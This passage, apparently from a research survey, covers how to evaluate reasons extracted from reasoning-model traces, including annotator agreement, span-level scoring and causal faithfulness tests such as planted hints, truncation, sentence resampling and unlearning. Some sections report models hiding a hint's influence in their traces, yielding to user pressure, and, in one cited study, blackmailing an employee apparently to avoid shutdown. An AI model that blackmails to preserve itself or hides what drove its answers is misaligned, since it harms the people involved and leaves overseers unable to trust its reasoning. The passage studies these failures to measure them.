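Annotators find it hard to agree on where a statement starts and ends when they can mark any stretch of text. Trautmann and colleagues first asked three trained experts to mark the shortest passage that formed an argument on its own. Agreement was only 0.51, partly because one expert's typical passage was nine words long and another's was 16. The researchers then required each passage to complete the sentence "[Topic] should be supported because…" or its opposite. The experts' typical passages were then 15 to 17 words long, and agreement rose to 0.61. A similar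 template, such as "Ash will feel proud because…", could help annotators of reasoning traces, although it would exclude reasons that make sense only with the sentence before them.

Boundaries are much easier to agree on when the units are mostly whole sentences. In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), annotators of Chinese student essays reached an agreement of 0.95 on where argument units began and ended but 0.68 on how the units related to each other, a difference that a single agreement figure would not have shown.

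Assigning reasons to options is fairly reliable when the reasons are already separate. For *Jev-ToM* (2026), three annotators judged whether each reason, if true, would support the answer attached to it. All three accepted the official answer's reason and its link to that answer on 75 of 90 questions. But on 30 questions, at least one annotator also accepted a different answer with its own reason.

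People and models also agree well about which answer a longer text favours. In *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), OpenAI's o3 identified the answer that a model's reasoning, explanation or final response supported. Its choices matched human annotations with an F1 of 0.952 across 1,035 decisions. Agreement may be lower for short extracts, because a clause such as "so passing now would alleviate that" doesn't name an option, whereas a whole trace usually states its conclusion.

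Stance is harder to judge from a single statement. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements from deliberations as supporting, neutral or opposing. All four agreed on only 37.5% of them. Some of that disagreement comes from the neutral category, which CoT2EL doesn't have, but forcing annotators to pick a side would not make an ambiguous statement clearer.

Two studies measured agreement between people labelling reasoning traces, though the labels were for types of reasoning, not answer options. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), three people labelled each of 84 passages, with an agreement of 0.67. GPT-5 matched the majority's label for 64 of the passages. In *MR-Align* (2025), two people gave each of 775 steps one or two labels from a list of 15. They chose exactly the same labels for 51% of the steps, but for 83%, one person's labels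 included all of the other's. Annotators could also partly agree on comparisons in the Ash trace. One might record "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success" only as support for B, while another also records it as opposition to C, so it makes sense to report both exact and partial agreement.

### Measuring precision and recall

A better score would compare positions in the trace instead of wording. Amar and colleagues use such a metric for passage selection. They number the tokens of the source text, which are roughly its words and punctuation marks, and let T_p be the set of tokens the program selected and T_r the set the annotator selected. Then

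Precision = |T_p ∩ T_r| / |T_p|

Recall = |T_p ∩ T_r| / |T_r|

and F1 combines the two, as for the discourse segmenters. To apply this to option-specific explanations, a program would calculate it separately for each option and stance.

If the annotator marks "then feeling accomplished makes sense" and "I think the best answer is B" as support for B, and the program finds only the first, it has found five of the twelve marked words, ignoring punctuation. Its precision is 1, recall 0.42 and F1 0.59, whereas Chen and colleagues' rule would give it a perfect score. These scores also reveal when the program selects too much. If it stores "Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment" as opposition to A and the annotator marked only the part from "but" onwards, recall is 1 and precision is 0.7.

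This metric also allows a fairer test of refinement. Someone would first have to find the source passage for each extracted statement, including the paraphrased ones. A harmless paraphrase would score the same as an exact copy, so refinement could improve the result only by selecting a better passage. Invented statements have no source passage, so they should count as errors.

Precision or recall is undefined when a list is empty, so these cases need a separate score. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, use 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of passages in the other list. The score is 1 if both lists are empty and 0.5 if the other list contains one statement. Reporting this score separately keeps easy agreement on empty lists from inflating the main result.

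Pairs of Trautmann and colleagues' experts reached an average F1 of 0.76 on tokens marked as supporting, opposing or neither. Amar and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 to 0.72 for four of the selection datasets they reused. In their own check on 105 instructions, agreement was 0.59 between two people and 0.61 between people and language models. An F1 of about 0.75 would be a strong result for extraction from traces, and a much higher one would be a reason to check whether the task was unusually easy. The best prompted model in Amar and colleagues' tests, a 2024 version of GPT-4, averaged only 52 out of 100 across six selection tasks. Newer models don't necessarily match people on exact boundaries either. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation of translation errors overlapped with an F1 of 0.45, while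 four models' annotations overlapped with the human rounds at about 0.31.

### Separating errors of option and stance

Kasner and colleagues calculate F1 twice, once ignoring the category of each passage and once requiring it to match. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the error comes from wrong categories. Extraction from traces needs three F1 scores. The first requires only the right passage, the second also requires the right option, and the third also requires the right stance. If the program finds "Proud could also be there" but stores it as opposition to C, the result is correct under the first two scores but not the third.

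Trautmann and colleagues' best model found arguments on new topics almost as well as on topics it had seen in training, but it was worse at identifying which side they were on. Its F1 for separating arguments from other text was 0.78 on seen topics and 0.77 on new ones. When it also had to get the stance right, its F1 was 0.70 on seen topics and 0.62 on new ones.

Simple accuracy can be misleading for stance because supporting statements are so common. Sixteen of the 18 entries for the Ash trace are supportive, so a program that labelled everything "support" would be right 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

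κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the program that always answers "support", both are 0.89 and kappa is 0.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations of AI systems' reasoning and agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. Nearly all the annotations were correct, so the formula puts chance agreement at about 92%, which leaves even careful experts little room to exceed it. Publishing raw agreement alongside kappa, with separate precision and recall for opposing statements, addresses this problem. Opposition isn't necessarily harder to recognise than support. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators marked only 0.9% of the possible pairs of statements as attacks, yet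 their kappa was 0.74 for attacks and 0.71 for support.

### Running a stronger test

At least two people, and preferably three, should annotate every trace without seeing the program's output. In work by Lee and colleagues, automatic links between reasoning steps scored an F1 of 0.65 against annotations that people had made from scratch, and 0.87 against 30 others that the researchers had made by editing the automatic output. The traces may have differed in difficulty, but the gap may also exist because people who start from a program's answer are likely to leave doubtful parts of it unchanged.

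The annotators should agree on their instructions using a few practice traces, then work independently on the rest. When they disagree, keeping both versions is better than forcing a single answer. Amar and colleagues compare a program's selection with each reference and keep the highest F1. Taking the highest score is reasonable when several selections are acceptable, but it is generous, so the average over all references should be reported too.

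A reviewer should also check a sample of the disagreements without knowing which statements came from the human annotator, because the human reference can be wrong. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 passages that paid annotators had marked as errors in computer-written reports, and judged only 49 of the annotations fully correct. In another 17, the annotators had found a real problem but given it the wrong category. Trained annotators may well do better on reasoning traces, and the review would show whether they did.

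In the same review, annotators can sort the program's mistakes into the types from the previous section, such as missing context, wrong option and wrong stance, and count each type before and after refinement. Restoring the trace's wording should reduce paraphrases. If missing conditions increase at the same time, the discourse units are too short.

Finally, the results need confidence intervals. Statements from the same trace aren't independent, since one misread passage can affect several of them, so the intervals should come from resampling whole traces. Amar and colleagues resample their benchmark in a similar way, drawing test instances at random with replacement 10,000 times. With only ten traces per dataset, the intervals could be wide, which is a good reason to annotate more traces before comparing extraction methods.

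## Testing whether the extracted reasons drove the model's answer

As the Ash question with the teacher's hint showed, an extract can match the trace perfectly and still be wrong about why the model chose its answer. Human annotators can't detect this, because they read the same trace. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar gap in research that uses language models to account for human choices. One system can predict a choice, and another can write a believable reason for it, without either identifying the cause. Wang's rule is to credit evidence only with the strongest claim it supports, so agreement with an annotator shows only that the trace contains the reason. To show that the reason affected the answer, someone has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

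Researchers can test whether a reason drove the answer by changing the question, the trace or the model's weights. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that these tests measure. A trace has contextual faithfulness if the answer depends on its text, and parametric faithfulness if it matches the knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer. A trace can have one without the other. Removing a written reason may not change the answer if the model already uses the same information from its weights. The answer may also depend on a written reason that the model would not have used otherwise.

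### Planting a hint in the question

Turpin and colleagues popularized the hint test in 2023. They arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Later tests mostly use plainer hints, such as a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

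Newer figures are much higher for traces, but the gap between traces and answers varies widely from model to model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports these rates from a keyword search:

| Model | Hint mentioned in trace | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |

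R1's rate was 39% in one study and 95.5% in the other, so much of the difference must come from the questions, the hints and the counting method.

A hint test can show that a trace left out something that changed the answer, but not that the other reasons in the trace had no effect. It also covers only causes that a researcher thought to plant. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses a broader test, in which a second model is given the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. If its predictions are no better than they would be from the answer alone, the trace added nothing useful. Training gpt-oss-120b to write more predictive traces improved detection of hints by 35 points, but improved predictions for more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least", by only 2 points.

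### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues (2023) stopped traces partway and made the model answer immediately. The answer often stayed the same, especially with larger models, according to the summary in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). The same summary describes a 2026 study that read models' internal states and found that, on easy problems, the answer is settled well before the visible reasoning ends. In another study, models similar to OpenAI's o1 reached the correct answer in their first attempt more than 92% of the time, yet later attempts took up about 40% of the text.

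Truncation can therefore help show whether an extracted reason came before or after the model settled on an answer. If the model would already answer B with its trace cut off a third of the way through, a reason for B near the end didn't produce that choice, although it may have kept the model from switching to another answer.

When truncating a trace changes the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because truncation also removes facts and intermediate results. In *CRoS* (2026), two rewards for sensitivity to truncation produced traces averaging 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for a reward for correct answers. The short traces contained a smaller share of informative steps and often failed to derive the answer explicitly. They scored well on a test of faithfulness but gave an extraction program less material from which to extract reasons.

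### Inserting mistakes

In another of the 2023 tests, researchers put an error into the trace. If the answer didn't change, they took this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret with reasoning models because they often detect errors.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They interrupted each model's own trace at five points, inserted something, and let the model continue eight times. The insertions included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, with at least five of the eight continuations reaching the correct answer in most cases. Early insertions did more damage than late ones. Irrelevant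 and misleading insertions could also make traces more than 200% longer, as the models expressed doubt and worked their way back.

If a model's answer doesn't change after a false statement is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have ignored the statement, or it may have read it and rejected it. What the model writes next usually shows which. If the test demands an answer right after the false statement, the model has no chance to object. *CRoS* reports that rewarding models for changing their answers after an inserted mistake led to less exploration and self-correction, so a model can do better on this test by accepting false statements more readily.

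Mistakes that models make on their own often don't affect the answer either. Lee and colleagues found that erroneous steps in recent reasoning models' traces seldom served as premises for the final answer. The result held for R1's competition mathematics traces when a different model annotated them. Many statements in a trace evidently don't contribute to the answer, and an extraction program will store them as readily as the ones that do.

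### Removing and resampling sentences

Extracted reasons are usually about a sentence long, so the most relevant tests work on individual sentences. The simplest test is to delete a sentence, or block the model from attending to it, and measure what changes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several such methods and notes that they need far less computation than regenerating the trace.

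Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose regeneration. They took 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 on ten difficult mathematics questions. At each sentence S, they had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it. They then kept only the second group's continuations that began with a sentence T of different meaning, and calculated

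importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Plans and expressions of doubt had the most influence under this measure. When the researchers forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the most influence. They prefer resampling because an early plan may determine which calculation the model will do, and forcing an immediate answer doesn't capture that effect.

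When an idea is deleted from a reasoning trace, the model often reintroduces it a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They tested a scenario in which models often decide to blackmail an employee, apparently to avoid being shut down. The traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which seem to state the motive. These sentences stayed out after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. A program extracting reasons for the decision would almost certainly have recorded the sentence about survival as a main reason.

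The same study comes close to testing reasons for and against an option. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate, and the researchers measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. Calling the candidate overqualified lowered it, as one would expect, but mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual in English and Spanish, often lowered it too. Most annotators would probably mark a sentence about such a strength as support for an interview, so its stance in the text would be the opposite of its effect on the answer.

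### Removing knowledge from the weights

Deleting a reason from the trace leaves the model free to recall it. Tutek and colleagues instead train the model to forget the content of one step, then ask the question again without any reasoning. They score the step by the fall in probability of the original answer y:

effect of step i = p(y | original model) − p(y | model after unlearning step i)

They call a whole trace faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the model's answer. To check that unlearning hasn't damaged the model more broadly, they test whether its answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset and its score on a general knowledge test stay the same. For Llama-3-8B on ARC science questions, unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted steps by 43% on average, while 98.3% of the other answers didn't change and the general knowledge score fell from 63.9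 to 63.8.

If the model's answer changes after it unlearns a reasoning step, that is good evidence that it relied on the step's content. If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another route to the same answer, or the step may have been irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound. People didn't find the steps that mattered most in this test particularly plausible as reasons.

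A single yes-or-no score favours long traces because they have more steps that could change the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead uses the share of steps that change the answer, so a trace where three of twelve steps do scores 0.25. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) skips steps with too few content words to unlearn, which might exclude clause-sized reasons like "so passing now would alleviate that". This unlearning method also tests how the model answers without a trace, so it is least informative where the model needs to reason at length.

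### Giving one model's trace to another

None of these tests measures how a trace affects the ranking of all the options, which matters most for human label variation. Chen and colleagues examined this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using seven open-weight models. Each model wrote traces for the ChaosNLI items, then answered after reading its own traces and, separately, those of each of the other six. This gave 49 combinations of reader and trace source for each of three datasets of about 1,500 to 1,600 items.

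To see how a model ranked the options, the researchers looked at the first token of its answer. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible one a raw score. They took the scores for A, B and C and divided each by their sum:

p(j) = sⱼ / (s_A + s_B + s_C)

Scores of 20, 15 and 12 become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. They compared the results with the labels of the hundred annotators in three ways. Accuracy is how often the top options match. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution P and the human one, H, takes in all the probabilities:

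JSD(P, H) = √( ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(H ‖ M) ), where M = (P + H)/2

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the options:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between an option's two ranks and n is the number of options. If a model has the right winner out of three but reverses the other two, ρ is 0.5.

An analysis of variance then split the differences among the 49 results into parts. It modelled the score of reader i with traces from source j as

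yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the effect of the reader, βⱼ is the effect of the trace source, and εᵢⱼ is the residual, which includes any interaction between reader and trace source. If accuracy were 0.60 with one model's traces and 0.70 with another's for every reader, the trace source would explain 100% of the variance.

On the MNLI items, the source of the trace explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy, and the model reading the trace explained 0.1%. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, the trace source explained only 8.7% and the reading model 83.3%. For rank correlation, they explained 13.1% and 71.1%. The traces determined which option ranked first, but the order of the options and their probabilities depended mostly on the reading model.

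The researchers repeated the analysis after each tenth of the trace, where they ended the reasoning and added a line asking for the answer so far. The share of variance explained by the trace developed like this:

| Portion of trace read | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 8.5% | 16.8% |
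| 100% | 99.5% | 8.7% | 13.1% |

The late jump in accuracy suggests that much of the trace's effect comes from its last few lines. Traces usually end with an explicit verdict such as "Thus choose A," which a reader can follow. Chen and colleagues didn't test traces without these verdicts, but in a similar test in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh had another model remove stated answers before passing traces between five models. On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning text still raised agreement between the models from 25% to 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. The reasoning itself can therefore influence which answer a model gives, at least in calculations, where the intermediate numbers nearly reveal the answer.

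### What this means for the losing options

Even when a trace leads every reader to choose neutral, the readers may disagree about whether entailment or contradiction comes second. On MNLI, that order seems to have depended more on the reader than on the trace. An extracted reason for entailment may be a good one, but it would be risky to present it as the cause of entailment's rank.

The third dataset, αNLI, can't show this split between accuracy and rank correlation because it has only two options. If the trace determines which option ranks first, it also determines which ranks second, so the two measures carry the same information. The trace explained 99.4% of the variance in both. SNLI, which has three options like MNLI, shows the split again, with the trace explaining 98.6% of the variance in accuracy and 3.3% in rank correlation.

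These percentages describe only differences among the 49 results, so an effect common to all traces doesn't count towards the trace's share. Reading a trace brought models closer to the human distribution in nearly every pairing, but that shared improvement is part of the average μ. Similarly, if all seven models write much the same things about the losing options, swapping traces changes little and the trace gets a small share, even if those statements matter. A share of 99.5% also doesn't imply a large effect, since the seven models' accuracies on MNLI with their own full traces ranged only from 0.609 to 0.689.

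The method of computing probabilities may also have inflated the reader's share of the Jensen–Shannon distance. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example above would change the probabilities to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, so a model with generally higher scores gets more even probabilities. The softmax function, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, doesn't have this problem. When Chen and colleagues used it as a check, the shares were 77.1% for the reader and 13.3% for the trace, which supports the same conclusion slightly less strongly. Rank correlation also avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

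First-token scores may also differ from what the model then writes. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which a model under pressure from a user reasoned to the correct option but then gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the scores just before the answer still favoured the correct letter. It makes sense to sample some full answers to check for this.

### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

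Barez and colleagues argue against treating a trace as an explanation without further tests. They set four conditions for a faithful trace: its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. If a hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace fails the third condition and often the first two.

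Some evidence that traces can be unfaithful doesn't involve hints. In some traces, a model miscalculates a length as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without ever correcting itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, but its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying. Many researchers still rely on traces. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on traces being faithful. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

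Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts an incomplete account as a false one. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the same traces. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. With Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning individual steps changed the answer in at least half the cases they could test.

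They also sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n traces mention it, that chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's hint, it approached 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, it barely rose. This measure is generous. If only 10 of 100 traces mention a hint, faithful@16 is already about 0.84, and someone who extracts reasons from a single trace will still miss the hint nine times out of ten.

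Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and trace c, and let x_h and c_h be the hinted question and the trace the model wrote for it. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

both averaged over questions. For the Ash question, the indirect effect would come from pairing the original question with the trace the model wrote after seeing the teacher's opinion. If "proud" becomes more likely, the trace has carried the teacher's influence without mentioning the teacher. With the professor's hint, this effect was significant for all three small models on all three datasets. The traces also lowered the combined probability of the other options, although that is partly arithmetic, since a gain for one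 option usually comes at the expense of the rest.

Macar and colleagues found the same with 40 questions for which hints had led the model to the hinted answer. They took traces that didn't mention the hint and added them, a few sentences at a time, to prompts without the hint. The hinted answer gradually became more likely, and no single sentence was responsible. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

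One weakness in the reply is the model used to label whether a trace mentioned the hint. Its labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, but its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. Agreement could be high despite this because mentions were rare. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces without any hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

They have shown that the reasons in a trace can contribute to the answer even when the trace leaves out a hint. In the Ash example, the sentence about pride could contribute even though the explanation leaves out the teacher. This doesn't establish that the trace explains the answer, and they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues cite the reply in the November 2026 version of their paper and accept that hint tests can overstate the problem and that a trace needn't describe every computation.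 The reply doesn't undermine their call for testing, and it recommends several tests.

### Detecting an unfaithful trace

Most of these results are averages, but someone reading an explanation wants to know whether that particular trace is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or an answer that seems to have come before its justification. They agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. They judged 185 of the 790 traces that ended in a correct answer to be unfaithful, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a trace is faithful.

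The team then tried eleven detection methods. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of three of them on traces by Llama-3.1-8B, with random guessing for comparison:

| Subject | Random guessing | Early answers | Inserted mistakes | Model judging the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 35.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 77.7 |
| Factual questions | 42.7 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 69.7 |
| Mathematics | 37.4 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
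| Biology | 43.8 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 79.2 |

The judge scored much lower on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 41.6 and 54.7. Inserted mistakes worked best in mathematics, where each step usually depends on the one before it.

The experts had no access to the models' internal computation, so they judged the traces by reading them. This gives a model that reads for similar signs an advantage over a test that intervenes, so the benchmark does not establish that asking a model to read the trace is the best test of what caused the answer. A well-written trace with no gaps could fool both the experts and the model. The benchmark is more useful for finding suspicious-looking traces than for certifying the others.

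### A proposed removal test for a single option

Existing tests work on whole traces or single sentences, while an option-specific explanation is a set of sentences. A natural test would remove all the sentences supporting one option and measure how far that option's probability falls. Removing any text may change the probability, so the test needs a control that removes an equally long stretch of unrelated text from a similar position.

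Let Sₓ be the supporting statements for option x, and R the unrelated text. The effect of the support is then

effect(x) = g(x | Q, T without R) − g(x | Q, T without Sₓ)

where g is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps changes near 0 and 1 visible. Suppose that "relieved" has a probability of 0.28 after the removal of unrelated text and 0.18 after the removal of its support. The effect is −0.94 + 1.52, or about 0.57. An effect near zero would mean that the reasons for relief made little difference as text. (These numbers are invented, as nobody seems to have run this test.)

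The Ash trace shows some practical problems. It ends with "I think the best answer is B." Conclusions like this strongly determine which option wins, so they must be removed from every version of the trace before testing. Two of the six statements supporting "relieved" also support "accomplished", so removing them affects both options, and the results should therefore include the change in every option's probability. Such a short trace also has very little unrelated text apart from the repeated list of options, so longer traces would be easier to test.

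Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the effect will be large for winning options and small for losing ones. If it is just as large for losing ones, the shares of variance on MNLI were probably low because the seven models wrote similar things about the losing options.

Deleting sentences from a trace leaves unnatural text, with pronouns that refer to nothing and a "but" with no contrast. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may react to the oddness of an edited trace rather than to the missing reason. Accuracy fell when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased traces without changing their content, so style alone can matter. Blocking attention to the sentences keeps the remaining text intact, but it may put the model in unfamiliar internal states. In Bogdan and colleagues' tests, the effects of blocking attention correlated only weakly with those of resampling (0.20 on average).

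Regeneration gives more natural text. The model would rewrite each supporting passage from its start, and the program would keep only versions that don't support the option. Macar and colleagues' results favour this approach. When they inserted sentences meant to deter blackmail, handwritten ones had almost no effect, while sentences sampled from the model itself sometimes eliminated the blackmail.

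Redundant reasons also require regenerating the rest of the trace. If one reason for relief is removed, the model may write another, so the program has to keep checking the rest of the trace and resampling whenever support for relief reappears. This takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence would mean more than 14,000 per trace. It also introduces a selection effect, because the continuations that never mention relief again may be those in which the model had already chosen another answer.

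Deleting statements while holding the rest of the trace fixed measures how much the answer depends on them directly. Regenerating the rest of the trace also measures their effect through what they led the model to write afterwards. If neither test changes the answer, the model may still have used the same knowledge without writing it down, which only a test on the weights could reveal. For a collection of extracted reasons, running the deletion test on every option and regeneration on a sample would keep the amount of computation manageable. The collection could then list each option's measured effect beside its statements, with a blank wherever nobody has run the test.

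## Testing whether the extracted reasons match how people judge the options

People can find a reason convincing even if it had no effect on the model's answer, and for research on human label variation, whether people find it convincing may matter more. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the extracted statements to a judge model, having it rank the options, and comparing its ranking with people's. If the statements brought the two rankings closer together, the researchers counted them as better explanations of human judgment.

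By this measure, extraction beat both direct generation and no explanation on all three datasets. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the content of the reasons, because a judge can also use the number of reasons listed for each option. Changing how the judge is asked for a ranking can also affect the results as much as adding explanations does.

### How the test works

The judges were three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained only the question and its options. In the other conditions, Chen and colleagues added explanations and told the judge to consider them. These were directly generated explanations, the raw trace, extracted statements before or after refinement, or explanations written by people.

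The researchers obtained rankings in three ways. In direct ranking, the judge lists the letters from best to worst, such as "B A C", and any options it leaves out tie for last. In the first-token method, the judge picks one option, and the researchers rank the options by the scores it gives A, B and C as the first token of its answer. In the rating method, the judge rates one option at a time from 1 to 5, on the scale that Palta and colleagues' raters used. Each result is an average over three runs.

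The human ranking for Social IQa and CommonsenseQA comes from the mean of five people's ratings. For VariErr NLI, Chen and colleagues averaged the labels from three groups: the five MNLI annotators, the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, and the four people who wrote VariErr NLI's explanations.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of options. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same option ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n options,

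τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose people rank three options B, A, C and the model ranks them B, C, A. Both put B ahead of A and B ahead of C, but they disagree about the order of A and C. This gives two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

Spearman's rho, the rank correlation from the previous section, is 0.5 for the same two rankings, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

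Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the model puts in the human order, here two out of three. Neither measure gives extra weight to first place, so if the model had ranked the options A, B, C, it would have picked a different answer from people and still scored 1/3 and 0.5.

In the Ash question, people rated "proud" highest, "relieved" second and "accomplished" lowest. A judge that ranked R1's choice, "accomplished", first and "proud" last would order every pair incorrectly, giving a tau of −1.

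### Why ranks and not proportions

Chen and colleagues preferred ranks partly because four groups of annotators, who had labelled the same 15 items, agreed on rankings more often than on exact label shares. Four groups form six pairs, which gives 90 comparisons across the 15 items. The reported percentages correspond to identical label shares in two comparisons and identical rankings in 39.

The first of those numbers is low simply because the two groups differ in size. If four people give one label each, the shares come in steps of 25 points, and with five people they come in steps of 20. The two sets of shares therefore can't be identical on any item where people disagree, even if the groups think exactly alike. Measuring the distance between the shares would have been a fairer test. The figure for rankings is more informative, because the rankings matched 43.3% of the time, while two random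 orderings of three options would match only one time in six.

The 15 items were also unusually contentious. Jiang and colleagues built LiveNLI mostly from items that annotators had already disagreed on (110 of 122), and ChaosNLI contains only such items. The shares and rankings are probably both more stable on ordinary questions.

Ranks work equally well for votes, ratings and multiple-label annotations, but they ignore margins. A split of 51 to 49 gives the same ranking as one of 99 to 1, even though that difference is what someone studying disagreement wants to know. In the evenly split ChaosNLI item about the parachute, one changed vote would decide the order. Chen and colleagues present ranks as a complement to the older measures and report both.

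### Results for one judge

These are the direct-ranking scores for the Qwen judge on VariErr NLI. R1 wrote all the explanations except the human ones, and the last column assumes no ties:

| Explanations in the prompt | Tau | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 75% |
| Directly generated | 0.514 | 76% |
| Raw trace | 0.513 | 76% |
| Extracted statements | 0.569 | 78% |
| Refined statements, support and opposition | 0.571 | 79% |
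| Refined statements, support only | 0.605 | 80% |
| Written by people | 0.741 | 87% |

With the best extracted set, the judge puts about five more pairs in every hundred into the human order than it does alone. The raw trace hardly helps, even though it contains everything the extracted statements were meant to copy. Most of the improvement over the raw trace appears once R1 lists the sentences for and against each option (0.560), before the conversion to JSON. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges use explanations better when they are well organised and show which option each one concerns.

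On VariErr NLI, refinement made almost no difference to the judge as long as both stances stayed in the prompt, even though it had increased the statements' similarity to the annotator's wording more on this dataset than on any other. On Social IQa, refinement increased that similarity less but raised the judge's tau from 0.561 to 0.637. A higher similarity score in the annotation test evidently doesn't predict how much a judge will benefit.

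Extraction helped less when QwQ wrote the explanations than when R1 did. With QwQ, the same judge scored 0.570 with directly generated explanations, 0.574 with the raw trace and 0.610 with refined support. Extraction therefore beat direct generation by 0.04, compared with 0.09 for R1.

### Results for the other judges and datasets

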